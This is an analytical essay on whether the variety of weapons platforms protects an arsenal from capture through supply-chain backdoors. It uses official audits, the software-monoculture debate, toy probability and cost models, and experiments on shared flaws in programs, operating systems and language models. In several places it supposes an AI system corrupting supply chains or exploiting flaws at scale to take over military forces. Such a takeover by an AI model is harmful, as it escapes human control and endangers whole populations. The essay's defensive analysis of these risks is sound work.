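# Does the Diversity of Military Hardware Limit Capture Through Supply-Chain Backdoors?

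## The claim that diverse arsenals resist capture

A supply-chain backdoor is a hidden function that someone puts into a part or program before its user receives it, and that gives an outsider some power over the equipment. Weapons now run on chips and software from many companies, a large share of them commercial firms with no special tie to the armed forces, so a backdoor could be inside a weapon before it leaves the factory. It is less clear what an attacker would gain, because an arsenal consists of many platforms (models of weapon or military vehicle, such as a particular fighter jet or missile), which date from different decades and use different parts. Some people think this diversity protects the arsenal, because an attacker who corrupted the supply chain, whether a state or an AI system, would get a scattering of compromised machines and no way to command them together. Others reply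 that the same chip makers, operating systems and AI suppliers recur across many platforms, so the arsenal is less varied than it looks.

### How a weapon depends on its suppliers

Chips do the computing in a modern weapon. Some are ordinary processors and memory, and others are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), general-purpose chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. Chips sit on circuit boards, and a few boards in a housing make up a unit such as a radar processor or a flight computer. Software runs in layers. Firmware starts the chip, an operating system allocates its time and memory, and an application does the military work of steering or tracking. Devices that must respond within fixed time limits, including flight computers, need a real-time operating system. Wiring connects the units to each other, while radios, satellite-navigation receivers and maintenance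 equipment connect the weapon to the outside world. A different company may supply each of these components, and a hidden function in a low layer can affect whatever runs above it.

The prime contractor, the company that sells the finished weapon, makes only some of this itself. *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes prime contractors at the top, major subcontractors below them, and then lower tiers that provide parts, electronic components and raw materials. The US Department of Defense estimates that more than 200,000 suppliers are involved, but it knows much less about those in the lower tiers. By April 2025, officials had traced the country of origin of the top two tiers of suppliers for 30,000 of the F-35 fighter's roughly 40,000 parts, but they had this information for less than a tenth of the companies that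 provide the components and raw materials. The main federal procurement database does not provide the missing information. It lists the United States as the country of origin for 114 of 115 F-35 contracts, even though the prime contractor, Lockheed Martin, found Chinese magnets in the aircraft in 2023 and again in 2024.

The count of two hundred thousand suppliers does not measure the diversity of designs, since two contractors that have never dealt with each other may buy the same processor without any reason to know it. Such overlap seems most likely in the lower tiers, where the records are worst, because chip production is so concentrated. GAO reports the Department's estimate that 88 percent of all microelectronics production and 98 percent of assembly, packaging and testing take place overseas, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and China.

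### Access, denial and capture

A compromise can result in access, denial or capture. Access means reading information, such as the position reports that pass through a vehicle's radio. Denial means making equipment fail, and capture means making it carry out the attacker's orders. *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems*, a 2021 essay by the security writers Bruce Schneier and Tarah Wheeler on Schneier on Security, includes an example of denial, a tank that will not start, and one of capture, a missile that someone retargets in mid-air.

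Official definitions do not always distinguish denial, access and capture. *Supply Chain Attacks and Resiliency Mitigations* (Heinbockel, Laderman and Serrao, 2017), a guide for US military engineers, defines a supply-chain attack by its goal of "disrupting or surveilling a mission", which covers denial and access but does not mention capture. *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), guidance from the US National Security Agency on custom chips, puts disabling a system and subverting it in the same top class of effect. It grades attacks separately by "targetability", the degree to which an attacker can direct them at a specific target, for a specific effect, at a specific time. Capture is of little use to an attacker without high targetability, but denial can do harm even when poorly targeted.

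A foothold is the hidden way into a system, while a payload is the set of platform-specific instructions that turns that access into a useful effect. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* (2009) uses the analogy of a filing cabinet. The intruder needs a lock that is easy to pick and a path to the cabinet, which is much easier to reach in a Washington office than on the International Space Station. The lock and the path together make the foothold. The payload is what the intruder does with the drawer open, such as destroying or altering the papers. Spying and sabotage need the same foothold and technically differ only in the payload. An attacker could therefore have a foothold in many machines and still lack the means to make any of them do something in particular.

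### The argument in steps

The case for diversity as a protection runs roughly as follows.

1. Platforms differ in their parts, software and design.
2. A backdoor works only where the compromised part is present.
3. A useful effect requires knowledge of the particular platform, so each platform needs its own payload.
4. Control over an armed force requires many such effects to work at the same time.
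5. An attacker who corrupts the supply chain therefore ends up with scattered and uncoordinated control.

Engineers deliberately use a version of this reasoning. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, lists diversity among fourteen techniques for keeping systems running under attack. Diversity is meant to minimise common-mode failures, in which several systems fail at once from a shared cause. Engineers want to avoid a monoculture, a population of machines so alike that one flaw affects most of them. A related NIST control, whose text appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-29 Mappings*, explicitly mentions failures from supply-chain attacks and adds that diversity increases the attacker's work. It also warns that variety brings complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations.

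An arsenal fits this model imperfectly. Engineers who use diversity for protection install two different components that can do the same job, so that one keeps working if the other fails. The variety in an arsenal comes mostly from separate purchases over many years, and a submarine cannot do a fighter jet's job. NIST also distinguishes several kinds of diversity, including design diversity and supply-chain diversity, and an arsenal can have plenty of one and little of the other.

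### The reply at each step

Different platforms can share components, meaning chips, programs, standards or services that occur in more than one platform. The Defense Science Board (2017), a committee of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, found that most microelectronic components in weapons come from the global commercial market. The Department of Defense buys less than one percent of the world's application-specific chips and an even smaller share of commodity electronics, so it has little power to demand different parts. Schneier and Wheeler, in the Schneier on Security essay, also hold that many military systems contain the same foreign chips and code as commercial ones, though they give no count. The National Academies chapter, by contrast, gives the avionics of an adversary's fighter as its example of a hard target, because they are unlikely to run a commercial operating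 system such as Windows and an attacker would probably have to secretly obtain a copy of the software to study. Both points can hold for the same aircraft, since it may have common chips and very unusual software, and some of the disagreement comes from people looking at different layers.

*A backdoor works only where its part is present.* Nobody disputes this, but there is disagreement about reach, the share of platforms or units that contain the compromised component. If a component is common enough, it becomes a chokepoint. One compromise could then affect a large part of an arsenal, and the attacker can reuse the same foothold in every platform that has the component. In connected equipment, the harm can also extend beyond the compromised part. NSA cautions that components often trust each other in ways that show up only under close analysis, and that subverting a simple power-management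 part could be catastrophic for the system around it. Between platforms that exchange data, the harm might extend beyond the platform as well.

*A useful effect needs knowledge of the platform.* For capture, this looks like the best-supported step in the argument. An attacker who wants a missile to change course has to know how that missile represents a course. The effort classes in the NSA guidance give a rough sense of scale. The least demanding attacks take up to about six person-years, the middle class takes up to 50, and the top class takes a nation-scale programme. These are cut-offs in a classification, not measurements of real attacks. Still, ten separately engineered attacks in the middle class could take as much as 500 person-years. That would stop most criminal groups but might not stop a large state.

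Adapting an attack to each system may take less work than this suggests, now or in the future. Weapons often keep the same electronics through long service lives, which gives an attacker years to study them. The Defense Science Board calls fielded systems "static targets" and notes that public requests for spare parts often reveal which parts belong to which system. Automation could reduce the work further. A forum post, *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, links an AI model that finds and exploits flaws at scale to the simultaneous compromise of military systems. Because there are more ways to stop a machine than to steer it, disabling a system often takes less knowledge than capturing it.

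*Many effects must work at the same time.* How many depends on what the attacker wants. Commanding a whole arsenal would take an enormous number. Briefly keeping a defender out of action, or stopping loyal units from intervening, might require affecting only part of the force. In the middle category of the NSA scheme, a system's failure has grave consequences, but backup capabilities can take over and the failure does not cascade. In the top category, a single failure may cascade across many military systems and affect total readiness at once. The guidance defines these categories but does not disclose how many systems fall into each. Still, US planners clearly regard a cascading failure as possible, and variety elsewhere in the arsenal would help little if one happened.

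The best evidence that control stays scattered is a trade-off between reach and precision, which two official sources describe independently. Of the three supply chains the Defense Science Board distinguishes, the global commercial chain is the easiest to enter, but an attacker can hardly predict which of its parts will end up in a weapon, so precise effects are difficult. The chain that a prime contractor sets up for a new weapon is hard to enter, but an attacker who manages it will know where the part is going. NSA reaches much the same conclusion with its category of "blind attacks", which indiscriminately hit large numbers of parts or whole device families and carry a significant likelihood of discovery.

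The trade-off has an exception in the Board's remaining supply chain, which provides spare parts for weapons already in service. By then, the original makers have often stopped production, replacement suppliers get less oversight, and an attacker may know exactly where a part will go. The attacker can therefore both get a compromised part into the supply chain and target a specific weapon. This does not necessarily give the attacker wide reach, since a spare part for one platform may fit nothing else. The Board does not address this limit.

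### Where diversity adds work for an attacker

The Defense Science Board divides a malicious insertion into four stages, and an attacker has to complete all of them. The process requires significant effort and may take years. Hardware diversity affects some stages more than others.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Work that diversity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and planning | Learns about the target system and its suppliers | Considerable: each platform needs its own study, though public parts information reduces it |
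| Design and create | Develops the malicious hardware or software | Little for a foothold in a shared component; much for the payloads |
| Insert | Gets it into the target through the supply chain | Much where platforms have separate suppliers; little where they share one |
| Achieve effect | Activates and operates it | Most for coordinated capture, less for denial |

The Board lists the stages, but the ratings in the last column come from the argument above. The Board also describes how an attacker can skip creating and inserting a backdoor by finding a useful accidental flaw in a complex chip or program. It considers such flaws far more common than deliberate insertions, and reports that exercises by all three US military services had shown that this approach works. When the flaw is in a shared component, diversity can add work for the attacker only in studying each platform and producing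 the final effect.

### What each kind of evidence can test

No public study tests the whole argument. A direct test would need complete parts lists for many platforms and a realistic estimate of what controlling each one would take, and the GAO findings suggest that even the Department of Defense lacks the lists. The Defense Science Board described evidence of successful insertions in US weapons as "scarce" and noted some cases that may have been failed attempts. Because a well-made implant is hard to detect, this scarcity is weaker evidence that successful insertions are rare.

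Different kinds of indirect evidence bear on different links in the argument. Teardowns of weapons, together with supply records, can show whether platforms really differ in their chips, and surveys of operating systems, standards and AI suppliers can do the same for software and services. Mathematical models show how an attacker's reach grows as platforms share more parts. Laboratory experiments can test whether different designs avoid each other's flaws, and whether a hidden change to a chip can provide a foothold at all. Security testing of actual weapons, and the effort of moving from one to the next, bear on the claim that each platform demands its own knowledge. Accidents that stopped many military systems on the same day are evidence about simultaneous denial, but they reveal little about capture because no attacker was directing the systems. Known compromises of shared suppliers are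 more informative about capture, since they involve real attackers who had reach and had to decide what to do with it. Only scenario studies address whether capturing part of a force would be enough, and their answers depend heavily on assumptions about the rest of the force.

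## Models of how far one compromised part can reach

### The monoculture debate, 2003 to 2010

Most of the theory about diversity as a defence comes from a dispute over office computers. Microsoft Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that this near-monopoly endangered national security. When almost every computer has the same flaws, an attack that works on one machine works on the next, and it can spread without the attacker learning anything new. They called this cascade failure and gave as examples Nimda and Slammer, self-spreading programs that had attacked millions of Windows machines. Backup computers do not help if they have the same flaw. They therefore recommended variety, including a rule that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in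 a government or critical industry.

The publisher was a trade association that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, and Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* suggested that partnering with it may have undermined the authors' independence. Their argument doesn't depend on who published it, but it applies less directly to weapons than its later reputation suggests. Geer and colleagues recognise two kinds of attack that threaten a whole society, those on a unique and indispensable target and those that cascade. They recommend diversity only against cascades. For unique targets, among which they list military computers, they recommend concentrated protection.

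A supply-chain backdoor fits neither category well. The supplier's ordinary deliveries can put it in thousands of machines that have never communicated with each other, so the attacker gets the reach of a cascade without needing the machines to infect each other.

*Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), in IEEE Security & Privacy, pairs a shorter version of Geer's case with a reply from Microsoft's David Aucsmith. Aucsmith's main objection was cost. Organisations standardise because it makes computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and an organisation with several kinds of computer would need its custom programs written for each. He noted that airlines do not fly as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. He also used the biological analogy against Geer's case, arguing that organisms differ in many ways but share the same basic chemistry because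 it is efficient, and that computers similarly have varied defences and standard interfaces. In *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, Aucsmith (2003) questioned whether networks run "essentially the same software" and what "cascading failures" means.

Geer (2004) accepted part of the point about cost in a debate the next year, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, where he called the danger avoidable but said that avoiding it was "neither cheap nor easy". Armed forces have much the same incentives as Aucsmith's airline, which is a reason to expect them to share components wherever they can.

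Schneier was a co-author of the 2003 report but had moved some way towards Aucsmith's position by 2010. Schneier, in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), still held that a monoculture is dangerous, but found three flaws in the original analysis:

- Computers with the same operating system still differ in their patches, firewalls and settings. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million machines out of more than a billion possible victims.
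- Diversity takes money and expertise. One system that experts have locked down is far more secure than two that less expert staff look after.
- Two or three alternatives provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and they give an attacker more kinds of weakness to choose from.

All three writers accept that a common flaw can affect many machines. They disagree about how alike the machines are, and about whether money spent on variety would be better spent protecting a single standard system. Schneier's point about patches and settings seems weaker against a backdoor in a chip, which is present whatever patches are installed, although a well-configured network could still keep an attacker from communicating with it.

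The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it planned to give its desktop computers virtually identical software. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop that advised it to go ahead. The experts believed that configuration mistakes gave attackers the easiest way in, and that a single carefully built configuration would have fewer of them. They also wanted software that automatically varies its internal layout from machine to machine, since uniformity makes flaws in the software itself more damaging. This variation usually prevents capture by making an attacked program crash, which the workshop report lists as a limitation because availability is crucial in combat.

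### Five separate designs

A toy example shows how Geer and Schneier can both be right. (The numbers in all the worked examples below are toy numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and do not estimate anything about a real arsenal.) Suppose that an armed force has five platforms with independent designs and that an attacker has a 20 percent chance of compromising each one. For *n* designs, each with a chance *p* of compromise:

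- the chance that at least one falls is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or 1 − 0.8⁵, which is 67 percent;
- the chance that all of them fall is *p*ⁿ, or 0.2⁵, which is 0.03 percent.

If the five platforms shared a single design, the chance that all of them are compromised and the chance that at least one is would both be 20 percent. Diversity lowers the chance of total capture to about 1 in 3,000 but makes some compromise much more likely. The average loss is one platform out of five in both cases.

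Whether diversity helps the defender depends on how many platforms the attacker needs. An attacker who needs only one, whichever it is, is more likely to succeed against the diverse force. An attacker who needs at least three of the five has a 20 percent chance against a common design but only about 6 percent against separate ones. The platforms may also differ greatly in importance. In a column on the monoculture debate, Bradner (2004) estimated that an organisation with operating systems from ten unrelated vendors would have only about a tenth of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but added that it "might be an important 10%".

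The comparison assumes that a shared design is as hard to compromise as a separate one, but it could be harder or easier. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, argue that large suppliers often have better security than small ones but also attract more attacks, because each success is worth more. Even a good defence is likely to fail if it is attacked often enough. By their calculation, a defender who stops 99 percent of attacks has less than a 1 percent chance of stopping 459 in a row. Raising the rate to 99.9 percent increases that chance to 63 percent. A component in half of an arsenal would probably face more attempts than one in a single old missile, so the 20 percent might be too low for the shared design.

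### A vendor's presence and its control

Suppose one vendor supplies 10 percent of all the chips in an arsenal, each platform has 30 chips, and the vendor for each chip is chosen independently. The chance that a platform has no chips from this vendor is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. The vendor's chips are therefore in about 96 percent of platforms, with an average of about three in each.

Now suppose that an attacker who has corrupted the vendor can steer the platform only from one particular position, such as the main processor of the flight computer. The vendor holds that position in 10 percent of platforms, however many chips each platform has. The share of platforms with at least one of the vendor's chips grows quickly with the number of chips per platform, and is more than half with seven.

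Denial could fall between presence and control. If the failure of any one of five critical chips would stop the platform, the vendor has at least one of them in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, of platforms. The same vendor would then be present in 96 percent of platforms, able to disable 41 percent, and able to steer 10 percent. The last two figures assume that the attacker has a payload ready for each platform. Teardowns list the companies whose chips turn up in weapons. These lists mostly measure presence, and would be of little use for estimating control unless they also identified what each chip does.

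### Twenty payloads at once

Coordinated capture also requires the payloads to work. Suppose an attacker has a foothold in twenty platforms and has written a separate payload for each, and each payload independently works with probability 0.8. On average, 16 would work, but the chance that all twenty work is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. For an even chance of complete success, each payload would have to work about 97 percent of the time, which is hard to achieve when the attacker may never have tested it on the real weapon.

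This protects the defender only if the attacker needs all twenty. The chance that at least ten payloads work is more than 99.9 percent, so the failures would hardly affect an attacker who needs only half of the platforms. An attacker who had to stop every loyal unit from responding would almost certainly fail.

### When failures are correlated

So far, each outcome has been independent of the others. One simple way to relax this assumption is to suppose that a common cause gives all the platforms the same outcome in some fraction of cases, and that their outcomes are independent in the rest. Each design still has a 20 percent chance of being compromised, and each payload still has an 80 percent chance of working.

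| Outcome | Always independent | Same fate in 10% of cases | Same fate in 50% of cases | Always the same fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five designs falls | 67% | 63% | 44% | 20% |
| All five designs fall | 0.03% | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| All twenty payloads work | 1% | 9% | 41% | 80% |
| No payload works | almost 0% | 2% | 10% | 20% |

If correlation causes the five designs to be compromised all together or not at all in just a tenth of cases, total loss becomes more than 60 times as likely, while the chance of at least one compromise barely changes. Protection against total capture therefore depends heavily on independence, and the evidence on independence comes from experiments with separately written programs. Correlation is also a risk for the attacker, because twenty payloads that depend on the same foothold could all stop working if the defender found and closed it.

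In the vendor example, the effect depends on what is correlated:

- *Chips within a platform.* If vendors sell complete boards of ten chips, and this one wins each of a platform's three boards with a 10 percent chance, it is present in only 27 percent of platforms. It still holds the controlling position in 10 percent.
- *Vendor and function.* A vendor that specialises in main processors might fill 60 percent of the controlling positions and only about 8 percent of the others. Its overall share would still be 10 percent and its presence about 97 percent, but it could steer 60 percent of platforms.
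- *Choices across platforms.* If every designer copied the same reference design, there would be a 10 percent chance that the vendor held the controlling position in all platforms at once and a 90 percent chance that it held it in none.

The specialist vendor seems the most worrying of these for a defender, because neither market share nor presence would reveal it.

Correlation can also arise after the attack has begun, if the platforms exchange data. Schneider's workshop found that diversity can help an attacker inside a group of machines that trust each other. The machines have different weaknesses, so the attacker can enter through the weakest one and use that trust to reach the others. In the toy force, if compromising any platform led to all the others, the chance of losing all five would be 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for five identical platforms, so diversity would increase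 the risk it is usually expected to reduce. That assumption is extreme, since a foothold in one platform's radio does not give an attacker a working payload for another's flight computer.

A column in Communications of the ACM makes a related objection, arguing that two communicating systems are a single system. According to the column, two different pumps can be more reliable than two identical ones, but only if either pump can do the job alone, they fail independently, their designs differ deeply, and they work well together. Computer networks, it argues, probably meet none of these conditions. Another possible defence is to limit which machines are connected. In *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks*, Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2020) simulated networks that drop links between machines with the same software and add links between machines with different software. This resisted spreading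 attacks better than the existing methods they compared it with.

### What each additional platform costs

The probabilities above take the attacker's effort as given. A simple cost equation shows where diversity adds to it:

*C* = *F* + *n* × *v*

Here *C* is the total cost of an attack on *n* platforms. *F* is the fixed cost of the foothold, which includes corrupting a supplier and hiding a function in its product. The attacker also spends *v* per platform on studying it, writing a payload and testing it. Different designs raise *v*, whereas an attacker facing identical platforms would pay *v* only once. Variety among the platforms does not change *F* as long as they share the corrupted component.

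Suppose that a foothold takes 50 person-years of work and each payload takes five. An attack on twenty identical platforms would take 55 person-years. If the twenty differ but share the corrupted component, the total rises to 50 + 20 × 5, or 150. If they share nothing, the attacker needs a new foothold for each one, and the total is 20 × 55, or 1,100. Most of the protection in this example comes from diversity in the component, and a single chip shared by all twenty platforms would remove that protection.

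More generally, if the attacker needs *M* different footholds to cover the platforms, the total effort is *M* × *F* + *n* × *v*. Buying from more suppliers raises *M*, and designing platforms differently raises *v*. When platforms share a foothold, the average effort per platform approaches *v* as *n* grows, so for a large arsenal the argument depends on how much effort each additional payload takes. The formula treats *v* as constant, but an attacker may well get faster with practice. Security tests give some idea of the real effort. *v* is also likely to be lower for disabling a platform than for capturing it. If disabling one took half a person-year, attacking twenty platforms with a shared component would take 60 person-years, hardly more than attacking identical ones.

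Diversity also raises the defender's costs. Cowan (2003), in *Re: Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, a post to a security mailing list, warned against borrowing the idea from engineers who guard against random faults. Cowan argued that an intelligent adversary can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one, and the defender pays about twice as much to deploy them, so the defender gains no relative advantage. This objection applies to adding diversity purely for security, for example by qualifying another chip supplier. If an arsenal is already varied for other reasons, any protection from that variety comes at little extra cost.

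### A simulated network of 2,003 computers

Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, tested the benefit of diversity in a much more detailed model. Their simulated network has three servers and ten groups of 200 ordinary computers. Each ordinary computer has four applications, which call on software libraries and an operating system, and the model records which pieces of software can call or communicate with which others. An outside attacker enters through vulnerable applications, tries to take over the operating system, and moves on to other computers. The researchers varied the number of independent versions of each program, the chance that a version has a flaw, and the fraction of flaws the attacker can exploit, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

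Diversity helped when the added software was better than what it replaced. When all the computers had a browser with a 40 percent chance of a flaw, 40.8 percent of applications were compromised. Giving about half of the computers a browser with a 20 percent chance of a flaw reduced that share to 38.9 percent. Adding a worse operating system in the same way raised the share from 36.9 to 45.1 percent. In the model, variety itself mattered less than the quality of the versions. An arsenal would run a similar risk by adding a second supplier that is easier to corrupt than the first.

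When all versions were equally likely to have flaws and the attacker could exploit the same fraction of them, ten versions led to almost the same share of compromised machines as one. With ten versions, however, the damage rose gradually as the attacker gained exploits (working methods of using a flaw), whereas with one version it jumped, because a single exploit could open a large part of the network. Likewise, in the toy example of five designs, diversity leaves the average loss unchanged but makes sudden total loss rarer.

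In the model's most favourable result for diversity, using ten versions at all three layers of software reduced the number of compromised applications by 39 percent compared with a monoculture. The operating system was the most useful single layer to diversify. But in that comparison, Chen and colleagues gave the diversified software a 10 percent chance of a flaw and the uniform software a 20 percent chance. They also let the attacker exploit every flaw. Since they had found no benefit from diversity when quality was equal, the lower chance of a flaw probably accounts for most of the improvement.

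Diversity had a clearer effect on an attacker with limited means. In one experiment, the attacker had two exploits for each program, and each version had a 20 percent chance of a flaw. Increasing the number of versions to ten made no significant difference, since ten versions contain about two flaws and the attacker could use both. Versions beyond ten did protect the network, although each added less protection than the last. The threshold of ten is the number of exploits divided by the chance of a flaw (2 ÷ 0.2). This suggests that a handful of alternatives may do little against an attacker who can compromise several of them. Bradner, writing about personal computers, thought it next to impossible to find more than three operating systems.

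When each operating system had ten independent versions, an attacker who could pay for every exploit still compromised just as much of the network but needed almost ten times as many exploits. Chen and colleagues use the correlation 1 − *M*/*N* to measure how much shared flaws reduce this effort, where *N* is the number of versions and *M* is the number of separate flaws among them, each needing its own exploit. If ten versions have only five separate flaws, the correlation is 0.5 and the attacker needs half as many exploits. *M* corresponds to the number of footholds in the cost equation.

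These results come from an invented office network and assumed flaw rates. The model assumes that firewalls cannot be compromised and leaves out insiders, though a corrupted supplier is more like an insider than a stranger on the internet. A weapon may also have no connection through which an infection could spread. The finding that quality matters more than variety carries over fairly easily to an arsenal, but the percentages do not.

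The model gives all versions of a program a similar place in the network, but a shared component may be concentrated in the places that matter most. In *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*, Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues simulated a network of 12,000 machines in which a few hubs have a great many connections. They made a growing share of the machines vulnerable to one attack and counted how many machines lost all their connections. The network broke down when the vulnerable type reached 43 percent of machines if it was scattered at random, but at about 17 percent if it occupied the best-connected machines first. The researchers warn against treating these as hard numbers, but both are below the 50 percent limit that Geer and colleagues had proposed in 2003. A military component with a modest share could still be a chokepoint if it sat in the equipment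 that connects other platforms.

Diversity could also work better if it changed over time. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity* (Chen, Cam and Xu, 2021) compares fixed variety with networks that swap their software versions. Swapping in response to detected attacks slowed the attacker most, while swapping on a schedule improved security only when it was frequent and widespread, which made it expensive. A military could do something similar with software it can update remotely, but the diversity of its hardware is fixed.

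## Experiments on shared flaws and on hardware implants

An arsenal with many designs is hard to capture as a whole only if the designs have different flaws. A backdoor in a shared chip is present in every design that uses the chip. Accidental flaws can give an attacker much the same access, but separate designs may or may not share them. Engineers have studied whether they do since the 1980s, originally to find out whether aircraft and nuclear reactors could rely on several separately written programs.

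### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 advanced students at two universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check simulated radar data against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Once every program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any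 of a program's 241 results for an input differed from the reference program's.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But 1,255 inputs made at least two programs fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently at the same rates. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, which measures this gap in standard deviations, was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 is enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

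The excess is much greater for larger groups. If the programs failed independently at these rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, including two on which eight failed. This clustering would most benefit an attacker who needs many platforms at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not true when the computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. A shared teacher does not explain the shared faults, because every one in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and the students gave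 surprisingly similar accounts of what they had found difficult.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming. They considered 200 acceptance tests inadequate and the task too small, with a specification of only six pages. They also pointed to their own study at UCLA, in which six programs had very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered them around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*:

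- Their programs failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any of the UCLA experiments that had published one.
- The UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Faults in unrelated parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input.
- The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.
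- One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none.

A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later collected the same type of data on 20 other programs and also rejected independence, which seems to settle the statistical dispute. The objection about scale is harder to dismiss because programs of a few hundred lines are tiny compared with the software in a weapon, but the UCLA programs were small too.

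Diversity still helped considerably, even though the 1986 programs did not fail independently. Combining three of them by vote cut the average failure rate from 0.07 to 0.004 percent. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have reached about 0.0001 percent, so multiplying the probabilities greatly overstates the benefit.

The 27 programs also had the same job, whereas a submarine and a fighter jet mostly do different things, so their programmers have fewer opportunities to make the same mistake. The result applies most directly where several contractors implement the same standard, such as a military radio protocol. It would be very hard to prove that such systems are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability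 levels that life-critical software needs. For critical aircraft systems, that level is about one failure in a billion hours.

### Vulnerabilities shared between operating systems

Results for larger programs with real security flaws are more encouraging. In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) examined 11 server operating systems in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of reported security flaws. They removed unclear and duplicate entries, then counted how many of the remaining 2,270 vulnerabilities from 1994 to 2011 affected both systems in each pair.

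| Pair | Flaws in each system | Shared flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD (both BSD) | 153 and 279 | 57 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 426 and 444 | 17 |
| Debian and Windows 2003 | 213 and 560 | 1 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 and 90 | 0 |

In 28 of the 55 pairs, the two systems shared no more than two flaws in 18 years. Closely related systems share many more because they reuse each other's code, and 84 percent of the flaws in Windows 2008 were also in Windows 2003. Counting product names would therefore be a poor way to measure an arsenal's diversity, since two weapons with differently named operating systems could have nearly the same flaws if one system is based on the other.

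Different families of operating systems also share some code. The most widely shared flaw affected six systems, three from the BSD family and three versions of Windows. It was in the way they implemented TCP, a standard for sending data over networks, and allowed an attacker to deny service. Of the seven flaws that affected at least four systems, the three that let an attacker take control were confined to BSD, Solaris and Debian, while the three denial-of-service flaws all affected both BSD and Windows. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the expectation that it is easier to deny service across different designs at once than to capture them all at once.

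Age also brings some diversity, which matters for an arsenal that spans several decades. Solaris 8 shared 21 remotely exploitable flaws in the core system with Solaris 9 but only seven with Solaris 10. Garcia and colleagues also compared 17 releases of Debian and Red Hat and found that 85 percent of the pairs shared no such flaws.

Past overlap in flaws helped predict future overlap. OpenBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows 2003, selected as a diverse set using data up to 2009, had only two flaws in common over the next two years. An organisation that deliberately looks for unrelated systems can apparently find them. Military buyers usually choose an operating system for other reasons, so the systems they buy might share many more flaws.

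The counts could be too high or too low. A flaw that two systems share may still require a separate exploit for each, in which case the overlap exaggerates how much work an attacker saves. The database may also omit some affected systems. The entry for one flaw in a remote-login program linked to the Debian and Red Hat websites but listed neither system as affected. The study doesn't test whether flaws in different systems are independent, so it doesn't contradict Knight and Leveson. Two systems can share only a few flaws and still share more than chance would produce. The data also come from ordinary servers, and the real-time operating systems in weapons could overlap more or less.

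### AI models that make the same mistakes

Military systems can include AI models, for example to analyse images, or run software that contractors wrote with the help of AI models. Some writers on AI-enabled coups propose that armed forces buy from several AI suppliers. This would help most if the suppliers' models made different mistakes.

In many tests, different language models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, which mostly faced questions with more options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the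 same architecture. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even those from different companies. This is a problem for a military buyer, who would presumably want the most accurate models available.

The same data include two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. A buyer who only counted suppliers would have missed this similarity. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. The models may have had an undisclosed common origin, although the test scores cannot establish this.

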